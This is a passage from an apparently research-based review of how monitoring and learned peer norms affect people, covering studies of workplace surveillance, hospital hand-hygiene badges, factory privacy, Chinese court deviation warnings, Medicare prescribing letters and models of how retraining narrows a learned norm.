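The largest body of evidence concerns whether monitoring makes people work better. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) combined the results of earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*. The final version, published in 2022, covers 94 samples and 23,461 workers and finds no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers were more stressed, whatever form the monitoring took, but they had better attitudes when employers were open about it and made it less invasive.

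A separate meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, found similar results. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberately slow work.

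These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. A small average effect can still matter when an employer monitors thousands of people, and some of them may find being monitored much more stressful than others do.

An average of zero for performance could also mean that gains in some jobs offset losses in others. In *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, call-centre workers did better on measures of call quality when their assessments were closer together. Call centres are probably better suited to monitoring than most workplaces, because recordings capture most of the job. But the workers may also have learned what the assessors were listening for, just as some Kenyan clinical officers may have learned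 to write notes that would pass their AI checker.

It is unclear whether software with learned norms would have the same effects. Employees can't aim for a baseline they have never seen, which could make the monitoring more stressful than a known target such as 12 calls an hour. But software that flags only rare deviations might bother most people less than a supervisor who grades every call.

### Whether monitored staff break more rules

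Monitoring software, which employers often buy to prevent misconduct, may encourage some of it. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies of American employees. In one, a survey of more than 100 people, monitored employees more often reported taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, stealing and deliberately working slowly.

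The survey can't show whether the monitoring or the rule-breaking came first, since employers may install monitoring because staff are already breaking rules. The researchers therefore gave about 200 other employees a series of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. Those employees cheated more and were more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions, which makes it easier to act against their own standards. The effect was smaller among employees who felt their employer treated them fairly.

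The experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey, but cheating on an experimental task is very different from stealing at work, where someone caught by a monitor might lose their job. Thiel told Brink News that his team had found a strong correlation between monitoring and deviance, which in his research ranges from lateness to sabotage, but the average correlation in the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues is weak, at 0.09. Monitoring probably increases rule-breaking in some workplaces, but not by much on average.

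### Hand hygiene in hospitals

Monitoring can also produce a large improvement that later fades. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015; published in full in 2017) studied radio badges that recorded when hospital staff used hand-sanitiser dispensers. The data covered 71 units in 42 hospitals over three and a half years, and included more than 20 million occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. The standard was entirely a written rule, and the badges only recorded whether staff followed it.

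A norm learned from staff behavior would have been a poor substitute for the hand-washing rule. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports a related study by the same team, in which staff washed their hands on entering a room 43% of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% at the end. Software that learned from those records would have treated skipping the wash as normal and set an even lower standard for tired staff.

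The hospital units switched on the badges at different times, so the researchers could compare units that had just started with units still waiting. This helps to rule out general trends, such as a public hygiene campaign. According to UCLA Anderson Review, dispenser use rose 62% at launch, from about 28 times per bed per day just before the start to 46. Staff without badges showed no change.

Use kept rising until month 20 and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above where it had started, and the researchers calculated that at that rate of decline the gain would take ten years to disappear. Units where more staff already washed their hands gained more from the badges, as Staats and colleagues found, so monitoring seems to have worked best where a norm already supported it.

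When the hospitals stopped tracking individuals in nine units but kept counting dispenser use, hand-washing in those units fell below its level before the monitoring began. The researchers suggest that the badges had replaced people's own motivation, which didn't return when the badges were gone. That is plausible, but nine units is a small sample, and a hospital that drops a hygiene programme may be losing interest in hygiene generally. In the Virginia Tech study of truck fleets, the improvement lasted at least two months after researchers removed the monitors, perhaps because the drivers had also received coaching.

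The study measured dispenser use rather than infections. Some staff may have pressed a dispenser without cleaning their hands properly, though this is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

### The factory curtains

Written rules for hand hygiene are clearly better than what most people do, but *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes a factory where workers' methods were often better than the rules. The factory made mobile phones in southern China and had about 14,000 workers. Managers could see across the open floor, and charts at each station showed how to do the task. Bernstein had three students, all born in China, work on the assembly lines for a month. Only three senior managers knew who they were.

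The other workers taught the students faster methods, and told them to stop using these whenever a manager or customer came near. One job was to put stick-on covers with barcodes on circuit boards and scan the codes. The official method was to fit the covers one at a time, return the boards to their rack, and later take each board out again to scan it. The workers instead scanned the covers while they were still on the roll. One student estimated that their way of applying the covers was at least four times faster. When a supervisor was around and the line wasn't busy, the workers went back to the official method, which slowed the line down.

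The workers earned a flat rate, so they weren't doing this for extra pay. They also didn't tell management, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. They said that managers would want data the workers didn't have, and that anyone who departed from the chart would get the blame if something went wrong.

Bernstein then ran an experiment on lines making wireless data cards. When he had a single curtain put up between two lines, a worker said they would be much more productive if curtains enclosed the whole line. He dropped his original plan and tested her idea. Each of the 16 lines had a day crew and a night crew. He randomly chose two lines and enclosed them for five months. The table gives the average number of defect-free units per hour.

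| Lines | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Open | 219.1 | 218.2 |

The lines enclosed by curtains gained 24.0 units while the open lines lost 0.9, an estimated effect of 24.9 units, or about 11.5%. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%. When he adjusted for lasting differences between individual lines, the estimate fell to between 14.5 and 16.7 units, or about 7–8%. Both estimates are large for a change as simple as adding a curtain, but only two physical lines had one.

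People sometimes work harder because they know researchers are studying them. Bernstein thinks this is unlikely here because the night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, yet night output rose even more than day output. But the crews swapped shifts about once a month, so each crew also spent time on the day shift.

### The departures that observation had suppressed

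Workers attributed the gain in roughly equal parts to quick fixes, experiments with new methods, and fewer interruptions and less need to hide things. Before the curtains went up, one bottleneck had caused a two-hour wait for an engineer who could authorise a fix. Behind the curtains, workers left their stations to help a neighbour who had fallen behind, and learned each other's jobs when the line was quiet. The computers that tested the cards displayed error messages in English, which most of the workers couldn't read. Workers on one line copied the messages down, got an engineering manager to help translate them, and posted the translations beside the screen. The students counted 16 innovations in the first week.

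Some departures were more doubtful. Workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves and sometimes inspected two phones at once. They considered this harmless, and the experiment counted only defect-free units, but hourly output would not reveal a fault that appeared six months later. The neonatal nurses' password swapping was also quicker, but it defeated a check on leftover drugs.

The study covered one factory, and Bernstein couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the busy season arrived and then the product lines changed. He notes that the results concern privacy for groups, and cites a study of supermarket checkout workers who became more productive when faster colleagues could see them.

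### How far the result applies to software

Computers still counted every unit behind the curtains, and engineers followed the figures and came when a line stopped. The experiment therefore supports measuring results while leaving people some freedom over methods. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output in their reports, and people from elsewhere in the factory went inside to see what was different. A system that tracked only defect-free output would not have flagged the sticker shortcut, and its figures would have helped managers discover it.

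If workers knew a camera was filming them, they would mostly have performed the official method for it, and a system that learned the usual methods from that video would have learned to flag the shortcut. A system trained on video from inside the curtain would have learned the shortcut as normal and might have flagged a newcomer who followed the chart. Written records were no more reliable. On one line, the whiteboard showed 240 units for each hour, regardless of the computer's count. A model trained on the whiteboard would have scored an accurate entry of 228 as an anomaly.

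Automated monitoring might suppress useful departures more thoroughly than managers did. Workers could see a manager coming across the floor and switch methods in time. With a camera always present, they would have to give up the shortcut or fool the camera, as some Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the steering sensor with a knee. In *Making transparency transparent*, Bernstein contrasts the occasional audits of fifty years ago with the constant observation that smart cameras and wearable trackers now allow.

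But part of the gain came from keeping away visitors, who chatted with workers on the open lines and picked up the cards they were assembling. Software does neither, so silent monitoring might reduce output less than passing managers do, at least until it starts sending alerts.

### Deployments in 2026

Several employers now use AI to check how staff speak. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses OpenAI's technology to analyse customer calls and score staff on more than 50 criteria. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, a chatbot in Burger King cashiers' headsets that tracks whether they say "please" and "thank you".

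In both cases, the employer appears to have decided what good service includes, so the standards are closer to written rules than to learned norms. A language model still has to interpret vague criteria. A call handler's score could depend on whether the model judges the criteria one at a time or all together, as with the 57 rules that Liao and colleagues tested. The word "please" is easier to detect, but a cashier can say it rudely or be friendly without it.

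In a New Jersey lawsuit, a remote worker alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). She says it took about 160 photographs a day, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. Her allegations concern the collection of images, not the accuracy of any alert.

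Other employers record staff to train AI. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes (Reuters, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). The software also took some screenshots, according to Roytburg's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). Meta wanted AI agents to learn ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus, and promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

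Such a model learns what people usually do at a computer in order to do the work itself, rather than to flag anyone. The same records could supply the baseline for behaviour-analytics software, so employees had to rely on Meta's promise about how it would use the records.

Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees initially could not opt out of Meta's mouse-tracking programme, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. Some feared it would capture passwords or immigration documents, or help build systems to replace them. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that Meta halted the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across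 the company could access the data, including private conversations.

The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta hadn't disclosed whether it had trained any models on the recordings. The company has indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. That would meet one of the employees' objections, but volunteers may not work the way their colleagues do. People who know software is recording them may also avoid their usual shortcuts, as the factory workers did.

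## Studies of professionals compared with their colleagues

Colleagues' past decisions can serve as the norm for a professional's decisions, such as how long a prison sentence should be or how much of a drug to prescribe. Chinese courts use software that compares a judge's ruling with earlier rulings in similar cases and warns of large differences. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurer for older and disabled people, has sent letters to doctors who prescribed far more of a drug than their peers. The courts' warnings affect more serious decisions, but the evidence on the letters is much better because Medicare randomly chose which doctors received them.

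### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

Chinese judges long needed their superiors' approval before issuing a judgment. According to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019), China's Supreme People's Court ended these approvals in reforms between 2014 and 2017 because they exposed judges to improper interference. But the court worried that unsupervised judges would decide similar cases differently, which had already happened in some local courts that dropped the approvals early.

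Its solution was a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases". Judges must search for similar cases before they rule. If a judgment conflicts with an earlier one from the same court or a higher court, the court's president and the head of the judge's division are supposed to step in. The duty to search is a written rule, but the standard judges must match comes from other judges' decisions.

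Some courts use software to compare a judge's decision with the usual outcome in similar cases. The software finds those cases by comparing the wording of judgments or by extracting facts such as the value of stolen goods. Suppose the average sentence in 200 similar thefts was 10 months, with a standard deviation of two months. A sentence of five months is 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so software that flags differences of more than two standard deviations would issue a warning. If the defendant had repaid the victim and the software had missed that fact, the warning would be a false alert.

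In 2019, The Diplomat reported that the warnings went to the judge's superiors and mainly concerned criminal sentences. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes systems that check a draft ruling before the judge issues it. Some of these systems also propose a correction. A judge who wants to depart from the earlier cases must first justify this to the court's leaders.

Some of these systems apply rules that people have written instead of learning norms. In an interview with Wang, *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, Columbia law professor Benjamin Liebman describes both approaches. Developers can train a model on past decisions, or people can write decision trees that set out what should happen in each situation, as they have in Shanghai. A warning from a decision tree shows that a judge has departed from a written rule, even if colleagues often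 do the same.

It is hard to tell how many judges receive these warnings. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) concluded that Chinese courts led the world in using automated analysis to monitor judges, but that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. In 2022, an official of the Supreme People's Court said its system reached the desk of every working judge (Chen, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*). But he was describing a whole network of court software, so not every judge necessarily gets deviation warnings.

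### How judges and prosecutors respond

The judges who spoke to The Diplomat's two contributors said that the cases the software found were often not similar enough to be useful. Experienced judges didn't need the help, although newer ones were willing to learn from it. Judges most wanted software that would draft their judgments, because they had too many cases.

Luo's fieldwork suggests that the software has since gained more influence over decisions. One provincial high court described this as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo finds that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it, instead of reasoning from the facts. The need to justify departures encourages this. If defending an unusual sentence takes an extra hour and annoys the court's president, a busy judge will probably depart from the usual one only in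 the most obvious exceptions.

This is evidence about how the system works and how people in it feel, but it can't show how many sentences the warnings changed. Judges who resent the software may also be more willing to talk about it.

Prosecutors, who recommend sentences to judges, can be influenced in a similar way. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports fieldwork on an AI system used in criminal proceedings. The system appeared to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentencing more consistent. But prosecutors who saw its recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have warranted it. Psychologists call this anchoring. The system also made it easier for prosecutors to avoid responsibility, since they could blame a bad sentence on the algorithm or its developer.

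The greater consistency and the anchoring may be partly the same effect. Suppose two people steal goods of equal value and only one repays the victim. If the prosecutor in each case accepts the software's suggestion of 10 months, sentences will vary less, but the two defendants should probably have received different ones. To find out whether sentencing has become fairer, researchers would have to check that the remaining differences in sentences match relevant differences between the cases.

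### Equal treatment and the unusual case

The argument for the warnings is still serious. The legal scholar Shi calls the large disparities between Chinese judges and regions in similar cases a chronic disease of sentencing. A defendant shouldn't spend an extra year in prison because of which judge was available that day, and judges may not know that their sentences are unusually harsh.

Warnings could also discourage corruption. A judge who took a bribe for an unusually light sentence would have to explain the sentence. Liebman told Wang that publishing judgments online already helps judges resist pressure, because they can say everyone will see the decision. A deviation warning could give them a similar excuse. However, the warning would miss a bribe for a sentence at the light end of the normal range. The warnings also go to judges' superiors, and the old approval system ended because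 superiors could interfere. A corrupt court president could use a warning to pressure an honest judge.

The main harm is to people whose cases are unusual. Liebman expects AI to be most useful in routine cases, where judges already know roughly what the sentence should be and need the least help. He also points out that Chinese courts are supposed to consider factors such as social unrest and the needs of poorer parties, which are hard to build into an algorithm. Luo argues that the systems force unique cases into standard templates.

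A norm learned from past judgments will also be out of date after a change in policy. Chinese courts went from harsh anti-crime campaigns in the 1990s to a policy of "kill fewer, kill cautiously" in 2007. A model trained on the earlier sentences would have flagged judges for following the new policy. Giving recent cases more weight reduces this problem, and China's search rules give priority to cases from the previous three years. But Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* notes that the rules also rank cases by the level of the court, and it is unclear whether a four-year-old ruling from a high court outranks a newer one from an intermediate court.

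The choice of comparison cases matters as much as the calculation. Luo reports that court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. If they left out every theft in which the defendant repaid the victim, the average sentence would rise and more lenient judges would get warnings, even though no judge had changed how they sentence. The published record also has gaps. Liebman says there is good evidence that cases involving powerful companies often don't get posted, so a model trained on public judgments would learn little about how courts treat those companies.

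Courts elsewhere can't apply China's experience directly, but they can't dismiss it either. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue that Chinese and common-law courts mean different things by "fairness" and "transparency". More uniform sentencing might therefore count as a success in one system and a loss of judicial independence in the other.

### Medicare's letters to doctors

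Medicare has tested peer comparison on doctors in two large randomised trials. The software was much simpler than the courts' systems. It counted each doctor's prescriptions and compared them with other doctors'. The norm was therefore learned, but people chose the comparison group, the threshold and the wording of the letter sent to doctors.

*Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) describes the first trial, which concerned drugs with a high risk of addiction, such as oxycodone and amphetamines. Medicare compared prescribers with others in the same state and specialty and picked out about 1,500 who had been extreme outliers in at least two of three years. On average, they accounted for about five times as many prescriptions as their peers. In September 2014, Medicare sent a random half of them a letter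 with a chart showing how far their prescribing exceeded that of their peers.

The letters had no detectable effect on prescribing over the next 90 or 180 days. Over the first 90 days, the control group averaged 461 prescriptions per prescriber, adjusted for length. The estimated effect of the letter was an increase of 3.5, which could easily be due to chance. The trial was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 1.4%, so it is unlikely to have missed a worthwhile effect.

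The second trial, reported in *Effect of Peer Comparison Letters for High-Volume Primary Care Prescribers of Quetiapine* (Sacarny, Barnett and colleagues, 2018), tested letters about quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to calm people with dementia, though regulators haven't approved that use. Doctors who got the letters prescribed 11.1% fewer days of quetiapine over nine months than the control group, and 15.6% fewer over two years.

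| | Addictive drugs | Quetiapine |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 1,518, in many specialties | 5,055, all in primary care |
| How unusual they were | Roughly the top 0.3% | Roughly the top 5% |
| Letters | One | Three in about six months |
| Message | Far above your peers | Above your peers and under review by Medicare |
| Control group | No letter | Letter about an unrelated regulation |
| Effect on prescribing | No detectable change | 11.1% lower over nine months |

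### Why only the second set of letters worked

Undelivered mail can't explain the first trial's result. The post office returned 131 of the 760 letters, and Medicare resent those to new addresses. Even if none of the 131 had arrived, an 11% fall among the other recipients would have produced a fall of about 9% overall.

The doctors in the first trial may also have been especially unlikely to change. Medicare had already investigated 21% of them for fraud or abuse, and a doctor who sells prescriptions knows that this is unusual before any letter arrives. But the researchers found no effect among the doctors who had not been investigated either, so fraud is at most part of the explanation.

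The threat of a review seems more important. The first letter didn't mention a penalty, while the second told doctors that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing, and then told them twice more. Sacarny and colleagues planned these changes after the first trial, partly because studies of tax letters found that mentioning penalties worked better than appealing to fairness. Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, also suggest that the stronger language may have made the difference.

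If so, the second trial is weaker evidence that peer comparison works than it seems, since doctors may have been responding to the regulator rather than the norm. The drug could matter too, because patients who depend on an opioid may suffer withdrawal and will probably object to losing it, which makes it harder for doctors to cut back. The two trials differed in the message, the number of letters, the drug and the doctors, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Medicare could do so by sending different letters about the same drug to randomly chosen groups of similar doctors.

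The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* found that comparing physicians with their peers improved prescribing in four of seven randomised trials. In one of those four, a British trial on antibiotics, the letter that made the comparison also came from a prominent official and recommended specific actions, so the comparison may not account for all of the improvement.

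### What happened to the patients

Doctors who prescribe less of a drug may also cut back on appropriate prescriptions. In the quetiapine trial, patients without a well-supported reason to take the drug received 5.9% less of it, but patients with a good reason also received 2.4% less. Doctors were therefore somewhat selective, though the letter was about their total prescribing and didn't identify which prescriptions were mistakes.

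Harnisch and colleagues followed the patients with dementia until the end of 2018, using records from about 85,000 people in nursing homes and 261,000 living elsewhere. The letters reduced quetiapine use by 6.7% in nursing homes and 14.8% outside them. The researchers found no significant worsening in thinking, agitation or depression, no significant increase in hospital visits, and no sign that doctors had switched patients to other antipsychotics.

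Among patients outside nursing homes, the adjusted death rate in each three-month period was about 0.1 percentage points lower when their doctors had received the letters. This would be an important benefit if real, since studies have linked antipsychotics to deaths among people with dementia. But the researchers compared the two groups on more than 20 health measures without adjusting for the number of tests, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

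The finding of no harm is more reassuring about the average patient than about those taken off quetiapine. Although the study's sample was very large, the letters lowered the share of nursing-home patients on the drug by only 0.6 percentage points. If every patient taken off it had become agitated as a result, the share of agitated patients would have risen by 0.6 points, and the study couldn't rule out a rise of 0.8.

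### When people learn that they are better than average

Medicare wrote only to high prescribers. If it had told every doctor the average, some cautious doctors might have prescribed more. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in household energy use in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*.

The researchers read the electricity meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and left notices on the doors. Each notice gave the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and tips on saving energy. On a random half of the notices, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average and a sad face if it had used more. The average was a descriptive norm, and the faces added an injunctive one by showing approval or disapproval. The table gives daily use in kilowatt-hours before the first notice and in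 the week after it.

| Household and notice | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High use, average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| High use, average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Low use, average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Low use, average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Schultz and colleagues conclude that people move toward the average from both sides. High users cut back, but low users who learned they were below average used more, unless they were also shown a happy face as a sign of approval. The results were similar three weeks after the second notice.

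Every group in the experiment received a notice, so the changes may partly be a return to normal (regression to the mean). For example, a household may have used little at first only because the family was away. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) tested for this in students' consumption of fruit and unhealthy snacks by including groups that received no message. The messages had no effect compared with those groups.

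The researchers assigned the happy face at random, so regression to the mean should have raised usage equally in both groups of low users and can't explain a difference between them. But the evidence that the face had an effect isn't strong. Judging from the reported statistics, if the face did nothing, a gap as large as the one between +0.89 and +0.24 would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and one as large as the gap at the later reading about 4% of the time. Approval plausibly has an effect, but it would be a mistake to rely on this experiment alone.

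Larger trials with proper control groups show that such comparisons reduce energy use on average. Allcott (2009), in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, studied 80,000 households in Minnesota and found that monthly reports comparing them with their neighbours cut consumption by about 2%. Opower, the company behind the reports, later reached more than 60 million households. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018), revisiting their own experiment in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, cite average savings of 2% to 5%. They also cite a study in which some politically conservative households with high use responded by using more, perhaps because they didn't want to be like the people in the comparison. A doctor may likewise dismiss a comparison with colleagues if she thinks her patients are sicker than theirs.

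A hospital that showed every doctor the average rate of antibiotic prescribing might lead the careful ones to prescribe more. It could instead show the comparison only to high prescribers, as Medicare did, or say that a low rate is good where that is true. It could also replace the average with a better standard. Sacarny and colleagues describe a trial from the 1990s in which some doctors saw their own scores and how they compared with their best-performing peers. The odds that these doctors' patients got a flu vaccine were 57% higher than for doctors who saw only their own scores.

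### Learning from the most successful colleagues

Call-centre software has used a similar idea, with a norm learned from the best workers rather than the typical one. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who provided customer support by text chat at a company that sells business software. A tool built on a large language model read each chat and suggested replies, which only the agent could see. It was trained on past conversations, with extra weight on those of the most successful agents, so it learned which ways of handling a problem tended to go well.

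Agents could edit or ignore the tool's suggestions without triggering an alert to themselves or a manager. The study is therefore evidence about what happens when software spreads a learned norm, but not when it flags deviations from one.

The company introduced the tool in stages, which gave the researchers a comparison group, as in the study of hand-washing badges. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

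This is what we would expect if the tool was passing on the best agents' methods. A novice gains a lot from seeing what an expert would write, but an expert already knows it, and may do worse by accepting a standard reply instead of thinking of a better one. Novices also seem to have learned something lasting, since agents who had used the software still worked faster during an outage than they had before they got it.

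The agents' language converged as well. The researchers converted the chats into numbers that represent their meaning and used these to measure how similar the chats were. After getting the tool, less skilled agents changed their writing more than highly skilled agents did, and the two groups' chats became more similar. Some of this is automatic, because agents who accept suggestions from the same model will write similar things. It doesn't show that they came to think about customers' problems in the same way.

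In the call centre, convergence was mostly good for customers, because the less skilled agents moved towards methods that had worked. The factory workers behind Bernstein's curtains also improved by sharing better methods, though they had to hide them from managers first. But a call-centre company can check whether a customer's problem was solved, whereas a court's records don't show whether a sentence was right. The court software can therefore learn which sentences are common but not which are best.

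The experts' small loss of quality is a warning for an employer who wants to turn suggestions into alerts. The tool would be most likely to flag agents who departed from its usual replies, and the best agents might have good reasons to. The tool also learned what to suggest from the best agents' conversations, so if they start to copy it, later versions will have fewer new methods to learn from.

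## Models of how monitoring alters later training data

A monitor that changes what people do, like the call-centre tool, also changes its own training data. Nearly all the evidence on the effects of this comes from theory and simulations, because nobody seems to have followed a deployed monitor of people's conduct through several rounds of retraining.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it concerns. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model predicts that the borrower is likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of traffic forecasts, where drivers crowd onto a road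 after hearing that it is clear.

Write θ for everything a model has learned, D(θ) for the data that result when people use that model, and loss(z; θ) for the size of its error on a case z. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues instead judge a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice because changing it changes both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ* is performatively stable if it satisfies a different condition:

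θ* = the θ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*)

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces. If developers retrain it on those data, they get the same model back.

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss depends on the data. When the response is too strong, the model can swing back and forth forever. For example, a hospital's model might send reminders about a safety check only if the latest records show that staff usually forget it. If the reminders work, the next records show that nobody forgets, so the retrained model stops sending them and staff start forgetting again.

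Stability means only that the model's own data give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk of illness is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, the score might settle at 30%. The doctors then treat the patient only partially, the real risk becomes 30%, and the score looks perfectly accurate. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining reliably leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

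A performatively optimal model isn't necessarily good for people either. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If its chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%, a prediction of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But predicting 83% gives a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). The error falls because the higher prediction makes the coin more predictable, even though the forecast is further from the actual chance of heads, which is now 77%.

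Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from steering, in which a predictor reduces its errors by changing the people it predicts. A monitor could steer by making people more alike, without learning anything about good conduct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its forecasts remain practically indistinguishable from them, so accuracy alone doesn't show that such a system is valuable.

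### How a norm narrows

Suppose the doses that doctors choose for some drug follow a bell curve, and are measured in standard deviations from the average, so that their spread is 1. A system learns the average and the spread, and flags any dose more than two standard deviations from the average, about 4.6% of doses. Every doctor who gets an alert switches to a dose like those of unflagged colleagues. The system then retrains on the doses that patients actually received.

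If the threshold lies at a distance c from the average, the remaining doses have this variance (the square of the spread):

new variance = 1 − 2c × φ(c) / (2Φ(c) − 1)

Here φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the share of the curve below c. With c = 2, the variance is 0.77 and the spread is 0.88. The retrained system therefore sets its threshold at 2 × 0.88, or 1.76, and flags some doses that it accepted before. The table shows the spread over more rounds and compares this system with one that always flags the most unusual 5%.

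| Rounds of alerts and retraining | Flags beyond two standard deviations | Always flags the most unusual 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

The two-standard-deviation system settles at a standard deviation near 0.73 because its threshold is then 1.45, and no recorded dose lies beyond that. The records are now fully consistent with the norm, but the system rules out about 15% of the doses that doctors originally chose, three times as many as at the start. The other system never stops narrowing, because it always flags the most unusual 5% of doses. A hospital that adjusted its threshold to get a fixed share of alerts would have the same problem.

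Astronomers deliberately run almost the same calculation. *STATCONT* (2017) describes a way to find the background level in a spectrum by removing outlying points, recomputing the spread and repeating until the spread hardly changes. Astronomers want to remove these outliers, but some of a hospital's outliers may come from patients who need an unusual dose.

### What restores variety

New ideas alone don't restore variety if the system flags them too. Suppose doctors adopt the narrower habits, but each doctor's usual dose also shifts at random between retrainings, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Some shifts cross the threshold, the doctors comply with the alerts, and the threshold moves inwards again. By a rough calculation, the spread eventually falls to about a third of its original size, well below 0.73.

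Variety returns if doctors go ahead with some departures despite the alerts. The next table assumes that they keep their original preferences and override a fixed share of the alerts from the two-standard-deviation system.

| Share of flagged doses that doctors keep | Spread settles at |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.99 |

Overrides also stop the system that always flags 5% of doses from narrowing, as long as doctors keep more than 5% of the doses it flags.

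A change in circumstances that affects everyone can move the norm. Suppose the two-standard-deviation system has settled, and then patients' needs change so that every doctor wants a dose one standard deviation higher. At first the system flags a third of the doctors' choices. But the doses it accepts are now mostly near its upper threshold, so the learned average rises to 0.49, 0.71 and 0.84 standard deviations over three retrainings. The norm catches up, but doctors get many false alerts in the meantime.

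A discovery by a few people is much harder for the system to learn. If 1% of doctors find that a dose three standard deviations above average works better, the system flags every such dose. If they comply with the alerts, the discovery never appears in the records. If they always override them, the system still flags the dose after every retraining, because 1% of doses barely changes the average or the spread. It would stop flagging the new dose only after roughly one doctor in eight had adopted it and kept overriding the alerts.

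### Simulations with patient records

Two groups of researchers have simulated feedback loops with real hospital records. Their models learned to predict patients' outcomes rather than norms of conduct, so the results apply to monitors only by analogy.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. Models predicted who would die, and the researchers assumed that a false prediction of death could come true, because doctors might give the patient comfort care instead of treatment. If doctors trusted the model completely, every patient it wrongly predicted would die was recorded as a death in the new training data.

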